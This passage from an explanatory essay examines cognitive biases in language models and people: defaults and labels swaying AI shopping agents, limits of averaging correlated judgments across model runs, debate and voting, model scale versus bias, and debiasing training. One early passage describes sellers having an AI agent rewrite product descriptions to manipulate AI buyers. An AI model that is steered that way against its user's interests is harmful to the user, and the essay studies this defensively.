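Reasoning weakened the effect of the default, most clearly in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it. Reasoning also slightly strengthened the effect of the customer satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of making agents more robust. But the label result may not show bias, because customer satisfaction is evidence about quality, and a careful shopper with no other preference might well follow it. A fairer test of bias would attach the label to a product that was clearly worse for the user.

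The user's software can remove some nudges before the model sees them. It could copy the products into a plain list, clear any preselected choice, and present the list in several orders. Varying the order is necessary because Allouah and colleagues found that position effects persisted even when models received only a list of product data. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites could mark defaults and popularity labels in a form that agents can recognise, but a shop that profits from a nudge has little reason to mark it.

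Sellers can also adapt their pages to the model. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description to attract AI buyers. In a quarter of the experiments, one rewrite significantly increased the product's share of sales. Deleting the description would protect the buyer from this but might also remove facts the buyer needs. The shop also decides which products the agent sees, so reordering the list can't bring back a better product that the shop left out.

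## Averaging many judgments

Averaging requires only more judgments, not a better judge or a better presentation of the problem. It reduces noise, as it did with the three house valuations, but it helps less when the judges share more of their error.

### Shared and individual error

Each judge's error on a question has two parts:

error = shared error + individual error

Individual errors scatter in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in an average. An error that all the judges share stays in the average because it is the same in every judgment.

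Herzog and Hertwig's *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009) illustrates this with two guesses at a quantity whose true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 10 and 20. Their average, 115, is off by 15, the same as the expected error from picking one of the guesses at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 are also off by 10 and 20, but they lie on opposite sides of the truth, so their average, 95, is off by only 5.

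A simple formula gives the benefit for larger groups. Suppose all the judges are equally accurate, and let r be the correlation between two judges' errors. This is also the shared part's portion of the variance of the errors. If one judge has a mean squared error of 1, the average of N judges has a mean squared error of

r + (1 − r) ÷ N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Since N independent judges would have an error of 1 ÷ N, the group is worth

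N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent judges. For 30 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.906, this is 30 ÷ 27.3, or about 1.1. With a correlation of 0.591 it is 30 ÷ 18.1, or about 1.65. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1 ÷ r.

| Correlation of errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 30 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
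| 0.591 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low". The formula also leaves out any tendency of the whole group to guess too high or too low on every question, which averaging cannot reduce either.

### Crowds of people

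The classic example of successful averaging comes from a competition at an English livestock show, where visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 of the tickets. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1 percent above the true weight of 1,198. The competitors included butchers and farmers, and Galton noted that no speeches had swayed their judgment.

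A larger crowd did much worse on a less familiar task. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied 1.2 million guesses from three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a plastic champagne glass, and the players with the closest guesses shared 100,000 euros. Some guesses were far too high, so they used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses. (The geometric mean of 100 and 10,000 is 1,000.) It was 19 percent too low in the first year, 32 percent too low in the second and 86 percent too high in the third. Almost none of this error was noise, because each competition had more than 150,000 players.

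Professional forecasters also share much of their error, because they use similar data and theories. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, averaged predictions of US economic growth from four leading econometric models. For growth in the next quarter, before adjusting for inflation, the four models had mean squared errors between 18.9 and 21.6, and the averaged forecast had an error of 18.2. Averaging four equally accurate models with independent errors would have reduced the error to about 5. Averaging these four reduced it only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent models would have.

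The average was still useful because it did about as well as the better models, and nobody had to know in advance which models those were. Weighting the forecasts by their past errors and correlations gave an error of 25.3. Such weights are unstable when the errors are highly correlated and there are few past forecasts to learn from. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found the same sharply diminishing gains from adding professional forecasters to an average, and traced them to the dependence between the forecasters' errors.

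### Repeated guesses from one person

In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The gain was larger when people made the second guess three weeks later, perhaps because they had forgotten some of what led to the first. A preregistered replication did not find this benefit of waiting.

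In the casino data, averaging a player's two guesses did reduce the squared error, by 16 to 18 percent when the player made both at once and by about 30 percent when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess, so the delay may not be the only cause of the larger reduction.

Even so, averaging one person's guesses is a poor substitute for averaging a crowd's. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that players' lasting personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise in their guesses. Two guesses by the same player therefore deviated from the crowd's average in similar ways, with a correlation of about two-thirds. Even an unlimited number of guesses from one player would be worth only about as much as one guess each from 1.5 players.

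Herzog and Hertwig tried to make a person's second guess more independent of the first by basing it on new premises. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half simply guessed again. The others considered the opposite and decided whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again.

Averaging two guesses can help even when the second is less accurate than the first. If the true value is 100 and the first guess is 110, any second guess between 70 and 110 brings the average closer to 100 than the first guess was. Averaging reduced the error by 0.3 percent for students who simply guessed again and by 4.1 percent for those who reconsidered. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced the error by 7.1 percent.

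The advantage of reconsidering may come from how Herzog and Hertwig measured it. They took each student's median improvement over the 40 questions. White and Antonakis pointed out in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20 percent of the time. Each repeat counts as zero improvement, which pulls the median towards zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig defended their measure but agreed that the advantage depends on it.

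One of their steps may do harm. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes several experiments in which people considered whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. Their second guesses were more extreme and less accurate than those of people who skipped this step. The human evidence is therefore much stronger for asking another person than for any particular way of making a second guess oneself.

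### Thirty runs of one model

A single language model seems ideal for averaging repeated guesses, because a user can clear its context so that earlier guesses don't influence later ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much this averaging helps in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, usually by multiplying rough guesses at several factors. They then grouped each model's answers to the same problem into sets of 2 to 30 and took the geometric mean of each set.

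Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high is off by 1. The problems were hard for these models. Depending on the model, a single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth on 12 to 34 percent of problems, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 percent.

Averaging 30 runs reduced error by a median of 1.7 percent across models compared with a single run, and by 5.4 percent for the model that improved most. If the runs had varied just as much but had no shared error on each problem, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

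The runs did not influence each other. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error of a model's runs on each problem, the remaining errors of two runs were almost uncorrelated. But the average answer was usually far from the truth. For example, if the right answer were one million, all 30 runs might answer between 50 and 200 million. Across problems, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

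People's second guesses may improve as they forget the first, but forgetting is a limited remedy for models. Even when a model makes each guess in a fresh context, without seeing the earlier ones, its guesses still share most of their error.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards roughly a million. People's judgments of size show a similar pull towards the middle of a range. This bias explained a median of only 17 percent of the variance in the models' shared error, and mistakes in the answer key also explained little of it.

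The results were similar on 500 Science Olympiad problems, where teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.0 percent. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, the median gain was 2.1 percent, but one model improved by 21.7 percent. Runs of the same model shared less of their error on these questions, so averaging could cancel more of it.

These models are a weak guide to the best models of late 2026. Eleven of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion weights, the largest had about 73 billion, and Fortuna and Bertalanič disabled the thinking modes. They also instructed the models to state the answer before the reasoning, so the written reasoning could not improve the answer. A model that reasons first might reason differently on each run and give more varied answers. It might also make smaller shared errors, but this experiment cannot show whether it would.

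### Debate between runs

In a debate, each run receives the other runs' answers and reasons and can revise its own. Fortuna and Bertalanič had each team of runs answer, then revise twice. In teams of five, the typical spread of the answers fell by 93 percent. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five runs gave the same final number on at least half of the problems.

The shared error hardly changed. The average error was 2.28 orders of magnitude for a single run, 2.25 for the average of five runs, and 2.23 after the debate. In total, the error fell by 2.1 percent, with 15 times as much generated text. Debate improved the results for eight models and worsened them for four.

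Even this small gain probably did not come from the exchange of views. In a second set of experiments, some runs revised their answers after seeing only their own earlier answer, and they improved at least as much as runs that saw their teammates' answers. Seeing teammates' answers mainly produced agreement, even though the prompt said the goal was not consensus. The spread of answers fell in runs that saw them and rose in runs that did not. Because of a software fault, some runs saw a garbled version of a teammate's number, but leaving out the affected teams did not change these results.

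Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a similar result in people, a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made estimates converge without making them more accurate. Agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, whether among people or models. A user who sees five runs agree after discussion may become more confident in an answer that has not improved.

Other researchers have reported larger gains from debate between models. Fortuna and Bertalanič say those gains depend on how the debate is set up, and Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute most of them to the final vote.

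### Teams of different models

Errors are less correlated between different models than between runs of the same model. On the same Fermi problems, the errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so averaging 30 such models would help about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

On average, groups of the five models with the most similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than groups of five runs of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 combinations of models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a group of runs of the single most accurate model. Adding weaker models brought in larger errors, which outweighed the benefit of the extra diversity.

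Models also share errors on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

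More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The questions may explain part of this similarity. If the answer key is wrong, good models will appear to make the same mistake, and the few questions that good models get wrong may have an especially plausible wrong option. Either way, using models from several companies does not guarantee independent judgments or a neutral judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this method overrated less accurate models because it counted errors they shared with the marking model as correct.

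In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the vote of 15 models scored almost 10 points above their average of about 74.6 percent, and only four models beat it. The paper concludes that voting does not help, but it does help compared with picking a model at random. As with the economic forecasts, combining is a good choice for someone who cannot tell which source is best, but a user with enough test questions to identify the best model would do better to use that model.

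They also report that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7 percent of questions.

### When voting works

Voting over repeated runs helps on some tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023), who improved accuracy on reasoning problems by sampling several chains of thought from one model and choosing the most common answer. In later work by Li and colleagues, the gains grew with the number of runs.

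A vote chooses the answer that a model gives most often, so it works when that answer is right. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem correctly in 40 percent of runs and makes various slips in the others. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10 percent of runs, the slips behave like noise, and the right answer will win a vote over many runs even though most runs are wrong. But if the model misunderstands the problem in the same way in 60 percent of runs, the wrong answer will win, because a repeated misunderstanding behaves like bias.

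If a model answers a two-option question correctly in 60 percent of runs, the majority answer from 15 runs will be correct 79 percent of the time. If it answers correctly in 40 percent of runs, the majority will be correct only 21 percent of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on a set of questions only if the gains on questions the model usually gets right exceed the losses on questions it usually gets wrong.

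This explains why voting does well on many reasoning problems and poorly on the Fermi problems. A chain of thought can go wrong at many steps, and the wrong answers often differ. In the Fermi experiment, all runs of a model tended to miss by a similar amount in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič also describe a 2025 experiment by Chuang and colleagues, who took the median of 30 estimates from one model. Weak models improved greatly and the strongest did not, possibly because the weak models' answers were more scattered.

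Voting can also make a reasoning bias worse. Suppose a model admits a borderline student in 60 percent of runs under one wording of the question and in 40 percent under another, a framing effect of 20 percentage points. If the university takes a majority vote of 15 runs, the student's chance of admission becomes 79 percent under the first wording and 21 percent under the second, a gap of 58 points. The decisions look more consistent because the vote has removed most of the noise, but the effect of the wording has almost tripled. Averaging numerical scores instead would leave the framing effect unchanged.

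### Different information and methods

Averaging reduces noise, but it reduces bias only when the judgments err in different ways. Extra randomness does not make them do so. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of the models' answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1 percent at most. The higher temperature added individual error, which averaging removed, and barely changed the shared error.

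Averaging can reduce the bias from a cue if the cue changes from run to run, as when the options appear in a different order each time, because the errors then differ and can offset each other. Averaging thirty estimates made after reading the same random number does not remove the anchoring bias, because the number affects them all.

Using different methods of reasoning may also help. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the members of a mixed team different instructions, such as to compare the quantity with a familiar one, to set an upper and a lower limit, or to work backwards from the units of the answer. The team's error fell by 4.6 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

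However, a different method can be less accurate. When the models listed the factors and software multiplied them, the error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude because the models had chosen the wrong factors.

Adding new information is a more promising way to reduce the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated each model's estimates with a correction fitted to other problems. Teams of 30 with this correction had a median of 4.3 percent less error than a single uncorrected run, compared with 1.5 percent without it. The correction removed each model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but not its particular errors on each problem. To correct those, a model would need facts about the problem itself, for example from documents it looks up for each factor. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test this.

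Before paying for many runs, a developer can measure the correlation between the errors of different runs on problems with known answers. Whatever the correlation, averaging five runs removes 80 percent of the squared error that averaging can remove, and averaging ten removes 90 percent. After that, one run with a different source of information may be a better use of money than twenty more of the same.

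## Cognitive ability in people and scale in models

Averaging different models rarely beats using the most accurate one, so a developer might wait for a more capable model and hope it is also less biased. Research on intelligence in people suggests that greater capability would reduce some biases but not others.

### Biases that ability does and does not reduce

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, compared students' cognitive ability with their susceptibility to a long list of biases. Many of the best-known biases had no correlation with ability, including anchoring, framing effects, base-rate neglect, the sunk-cost effect and the error in the Linda problem. In a further experiment, abler students were less prone to four others:

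- Denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is more than 1.
- Probability matching, or guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70 percent of the time, guessing red 70 percent of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of cases, while always guessing red is right in 70 percent.
- Belief bias, or accepting an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable.
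- Matching bias, or choosing the cards that the rule mentions in the four-card logic puzzle.

One experiment measured myside bias, the tendency to judge a question in favour of one's own side. American students read about a car that, in a crash, was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car. When the car was German, 78.4 percent wanted the United States to ban it, but when it was a Ford Explorer, only 51.4 percent wanted Germany to ban it. Students above the median in cognitive ability showed as much bias as those below it.

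Each student read about only one of the cars, so nothing prompted them to ask how they would have judged the other. Stanovich and West (2014) note in *What intelligence tests miss* that the classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Seeing both versions can change this. Psychologists have found that people who enjoy demanding thinking are as easily swayed as others by the first wording they see, but answer more consistently once they have seen both.

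Whether base-rate neglect correlates with cognitive ability depends on the test. It did not when each person saw only one version of the problem, yet Stanovich and West list Bayesian reasoning among the skills that correlate with intelligence at about 0.20 to 0.35. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only 12 percent of the variation between people.

The students' similar abilities may have hidden part of the relationship. A comment on lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011) quotes a caveat from the research that the students' college entrance scores varied only 55% to 70% as much as scores nationally. Under the usual correction, if the students' spread was 60% of the national spread, a correlation of 0.30 among them implies about 0.46 nationally, 0.10 implies about 0.17, and zero remains zero.

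*Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, however, cites a study in which intelligence predicted resistance even to framing. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* argues that such mixed results come from real but small effects that only large samples detect reliably. The safer conclusion is therefore that cognitive ability reduces the classic biases only a little, rather than not at all.

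### Knowing, noticing and overriding

Stanovich, in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, explains the pattern by what a person needs to avoid a biased answer:

1. They must have learned the relevant rule, such as a rule of logic or probability.
2. They must notice that their first response may be wrong and that the rule applies.
3. They must hold back that response for long enough to work out a better one.

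Ability helps most with the third step, which takes working memory and sustained effort, but it makes no difference if the person never reaches that step. An able student who reads only about the German car may know that nationality is irrelevant, but has no reason to suspect that it has affected the answer.

The steps are easier to see in belief bias. Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71 percent of people accepted it. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form with the conclusion that some millionaires are not rich.

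People relied more on belief and less on logic when they had to answer quickly or remember something else at the same time. This fits the third step, because both conditions make it harder to sustain an override. The second step matters too, since people with higher cognitive ability suppressed belief bias only when the instructions explicitly told them to reason logically. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues, 2016) tested 250 people on seven bias tasks. Reasoning ability helped, but so did having less confidence in one's answers and requiring more confidence before acting on them. The last two should both lead people to check for errors.

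However, some people with high cognitive ability may not need to override anything. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), people judged problems either by statistics or by stereotypes. Those with higher ability found the statistical judgments easier, even under a deadline, and the statistics interfered when they judged by stereotypes. They may have practised the statistical rule so much that it became their first response. A right answer alone therefore doesn't show which of the three steps improved.

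### A prediction for models

Larger models can learn more rules from their training text, and a chain of thought gives a model room to apply a rule before it answers. Neither guarantees that the model will recognise when a rule is relevant. Scale should therefore remove errors that a model can avoid by applying a rule it has learned, if something in the problem cues that rule. It should leave errors where nothing signals a conflict, such as the effect of a problem's wording when the model sees only one version.

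Some results described earlier fit this prediction. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested with reasoning on followed Bayes' rule almost exactly in problems that were plainly about probability. In the admissions test by Echterhoff and colleagues, by contrast, each model saw only one wording at a time, and the newer GPT-4 showed a much larger framing effect than GPT-3.5, though in the opposite direction. But two models are too few to establish a trend.

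### Bias and model size

Knipper and colleagues compared far more models, 45 in all. They wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, made 25 variations of each, and asked every question at five levels of detail. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

Their paper reports that larger size reduces bias by up to 39.5 percent, but this appears to be the gap in percentage points between those two models (57.3 − 17.8 = 39.5). The gap does not measure the effect of size, because the models come from different companies, only o4-mini is a reasoning model, and OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size.

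Knipper and colleagues also measured how well model size predicted resistance to each bias. Size explained 20 percent of the variation in resistance to interpretation bias, which is reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event. It explained 12 percent for framing and less than 1 percent for representativeness, which is judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype.

Comparing models from one family makes the effect of size clearer, because their design and training are more alike. The table shows the percentage of biased answers from three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer.

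| Bias | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | QwQ, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 59.7 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Interpretation | 78.9 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 12.6 |
| Availability: judging likelihood by what comes to mind | 35.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Framing | 70.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 18.2 |
| Loss aversion: giving losses more weight than equal gains | 59.0 | 33.6 | 37.4 | 22.6 |
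| Overattribution: blaming character instead of circumstances | 54.1 | 41.8 | 33.1 | 37.8 |
| Anchoring | 43.7 | 27.7 | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Representativeness | 57.2 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 41.3 |
| Average | 57.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight biases fell as the models grew, but the average stopped improving at 32 billion weights. The reasoning model did better than the Qwen2.5 model of the same size on all eight. But reasoning training doesn't always help this much. DeepSeek's reasoning version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 gave biased answers 26.2 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for the original.

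Across all the models, reasoning training was associated mainly with less framing bias. This need not contradict the prediction, because the framing problems differ from the disease problem. In one example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. Both descriptions are in the same prompt, and subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better, so knowing that rule should be enough to avoid the error.

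Representativeness fits the other half of the prediction less well than it seems. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept guessing people's jobs from their clothes, and the question contained no cue that this was wrong. But, as with the electrician and the therapist, the guess may not be an error.

The scoring also makes it hard to distinguish bias from lack of knowledge. In an anchoring example, the model reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates and then estimates the state's population. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased. A small model might give that answer because of the anchor or because it doesn't know the population, and it's impossible to tell which without a version of the question that leaves out the number. Irrelevant answers count as resistance to bias, which could make weak models look less biased than they are. This may be why a Llama model with 1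 billion weights appeared less prone to anchoring than one with 8 billion.

A direct test would give models of different sizes from one family new framing problems, showing the two wordings of each problem first in separate contexts and then together. If the human account applies to models, larger models should answer more consistently when they see both wordings together, but the gap between their answers in separate contexts should be nearly as large as in smaller models.

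### Do biases grow with each generation?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models amplify human bias rather than mirror it, and that many biases grow with each new generation of models. They suggest that training on human preferences teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but doesn't remove the association behind its decisions.

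The five works they cite to show that biases grow across model generations all concern social judgments. Three are about social groups, and one of those three covers racial bias triggered by dialect. The fourth is about inferring character from faces, and the fifth is about biases that models develop towards invented groups. These findings matter for fairness, but they don't show that anchoring or base-rate neglect is growing.

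On reasoning, Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim instead that models often show human biases in exaggerated form. They cite three studies. One found human-like cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o, and another found amplified biases in moral decisions. In the third, by Binz and Schulz, GPT-3 solved half of the problems, so it is poor support for a general claim of exaggeration.

A model can also show an exaggerated effect because its answers vary less than people's do. In the disease problem, the share of students who chose the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. A model that always gave the majority's answer would choose that option every time under one wording and never under the other. Its gap would be 100 percentage points, even though each of its answers matched the one most students gave.

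The results from Knipper and colleagues show no general increase in reasoning biases from older to newer models. The share of biased answers fell from 40.2 percent in Gemini 1.5 Flash to 26.7 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash. It barely changed between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion weights, and rose from 43.2 percent in the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights to 45.5 percent in the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. All of these models are much older than the best models of late 2026, so the trend may have changed since.

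### Why scale is not intelligence

"More advanced" can refer to several changes that often happen together. A model's size is its number of weights. A later release may be larger or smaller than the one before, and it usually has new training data. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to follow requests, changes how the model answers but not its size. A model can also reason for longer without any change to its weights.

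More reasoning can alter a bias by itself. In Halimeh and colleagues' simulated grocery shop, increasing the reasoning weakened the effect of the default. The weights stayed the same, so neither size nor training can explain the difference.

An intelligence score ranks people by how well they do on a set of mental tests. It is informative because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. A model's number of weights, release date and reasoning length are not equivalent to such a score. The number of weights measures size rather than performance, the release date is an even weaker guide to performance, and reasoning length is more like the time allowed for an exam. A model's average score on many unrelated tests would be a closer match, but it would still change with the reasoning setting.

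The comparisons also cover very different ranges. Stanovich and West's students were mostly of above-average ability, while the largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many weights as the smallest. A strong correlation between size and bias across such a wide range would not show that models benefit more from ability than people do.

Separating these variables requires versions of a model that differ in only one of them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to give outside researchers copies saved at successive stages of training, and to keep old models available. With these copies, researchers could run the same framing problems before and after instruction tuning, and with reasoning off and on, to see which change affected the bias.

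## How far training transfers in people

Capable people often fall for the classic biases because they don't notice that a rule they know applies. Training can teach the rule and give people practice in noticing when to use it, but it helps little if they use the rule only on problems like those in the training. Even experts can easily fail to carry their skills over to other problems. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain well, are overconfident about general knowledge. Physicians' choices between treatments depend on whether they read survival rates or death rates, just as untrained patients' choices do.

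### Five kinds of distance

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on comparisons between studies that differ in several ways at once. They list nine dimensions of transfer and argue that a single average effect for "far transfer" would be misguided. Five dimensions cover most of the differences between studies of debiasing training:

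- Content is the subject of the problem, such as slot machines or choosing a college.
- Format is how the problem is posed and answered, for example as a multiple-choice question or as a business case with graphs.
- Setting is where people are and what they think they are doing.
- Delay is the time between the lesson and the test.
- Type of bias is whether the test covers a bias that the lesson left out.

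A test can differ greatly from the training in one respect and only slightly in others. For example, someone who still answers the same kind of question well in the same laboratory three months later has shown that the effect of the training lasts, but not that it extends to other kinds of questions or other settings.

### Rules and examples

The law of large numbers is the rule that a larger random sample tends to resemble its population more closely. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught it to adults and high school students in about 25 minutes. In one test problem, an old man who has played two slot machines for years says that the left one is fair and the right one is fixed. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, wins more on the right, and concludes that the old man is wrong. A good answer is that Keith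 has seen far fewer plays than the old man.

The experiment compared two ways of teaching the rule. Some of the 347 participants read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn that was 70 percent blue. Others read three everyday problems, each followed by an answer based on the rule. A third group did both. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition and a brief example, and a fifth had no training. Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems to which the rule applied.

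| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas (%) | Share of those answers that used them well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 54 |
| One-sentence definition | 44 | 58 |
| Rule | 56 | 67 |
| Examples | 54 | 66 |
| Rule and examples | 64 | 71 |

The rule and the examples helped about equally, and the gain from using both was nearly the sum of their separate gains. The definition alone made no reliable difference, so a reminder or a hint about what the researchers wanted cannot explain the results.

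The training transferred to new content. All the worked examples were about things people can measure, such as results in sport, yet they helped just as much on problems about lotteries or how much a student would like a college as on problems like the examples. In a second experiment with 166 undergraduates, examples from the same domain as the test problem again helped no more than examples from other domains. Fong and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because the domains were very broad and people took the test straight after the lesson, when the rule was still fresh.

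The results also support the idea that the main obstacle is noticing when statistical ideas apply. Across all groups in the first experiment, people used statistical ideas in 75 percent of answers when chance was obvious, as with the slot machines, but in only 33 percent when the problem involved personal judgments. When they did use them, they did so about equally well on both kinds of problem.

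Trained people might also have overcorrected, calling samples too small even when they were large enough. Fong and colleagues checked this on seven problems with large enough samples. On four of them, training made no appreciable difference to how often people made this mistake. On the other three, about 16 percent of trained people made it, compared with 10 percent of untrained people. Training did cause some overcorrection, then, but the effect was small compared with the gains.

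### A statistics test disguised as a sports survey

Fong and colleagues ran a stronger test of whether people apply the rule outside the laboratory. They randomly chose 193 men from a university statistics course and had an interviewer phone them at home for a "survey" of opinions about sport. The interviewer called half of them in the first week of the course and half in the last. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional first season is partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Of the men called at the start of the course, 16 percent gave such an answer, compared with 37 percent of those called at the end. On a question about why very high batting averages never last the season, the figure rose from 50 to 70 percent.

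The course had no effect on answers to two other questions, one about tie-breakers in squash and one about a study of married athletes, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. The men may also have learned some statistics elsewhere during the term. Still, the survey's setting and format were very different from those of the course, and none of the men voiced suspicion about the survey.

Longer training, such as a whole course rather than 25 minutes, seems to have larger effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett's *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* examined how graduate students in four subjects reasoned about everyday events, and found large effects of training in psychology and medicine. Because students were not randomly assigned to subjects, this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

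Fong and colleagues deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answer using statistical reasoning. They say brief training may not help with harder problems, and many famous demonstrations of bias use problems that almost everyone gets wrong.

### What a player does in a debiasing game

Interest in short training revived when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded games and videos designed to reduce six biases that affect intelligence analysts. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbour caught up in a fraud at a pharmaceutical company. The game targets confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error (blaming people's behaviour on their character when their circumstances explain it).

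In each of the game's three episodes, the player makes decisions on limited evidence and then goes through a review. Eight of the decisions across the game are designed to bring out confirmation bias. In the review, experts define the biases and describe real cases, such as analysts' conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The player learns how biased each of their decisions was and how they could have avoided the error. Finally, they solve practice problems and get immediate feedback.

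In one such problem, a baker replaces three of a cake's usual ingredients, including sugar, which is swapped for honey, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, people tend to bake another cake with honey. The game teaches them to change only the honey back to sugar and see whether the cake is still good. Much like Fong and colleagues' training, the game uses examples to teach a rule, in this case one for testing a hypothesis.

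Morewedge and colleagues compared this game with a 30-minute video that explained the same biases and suggested remedies but gave no feedback. In a second experiment, they used another game and video about anchoring, judging by representativeness, and social projection (assuming that other people think and feel as we do). The table shows how much average bias scores fell from the pretest.

| Training | Fall straight after training (%) | Fall at the delayed retest (%) |
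|---|---|---|
| First game | 46 | 35 (after 8 weeks) |
| First video | 19 | 20 (after 8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32 | 24 (after 12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26 | 19 (after 12 weeks) |

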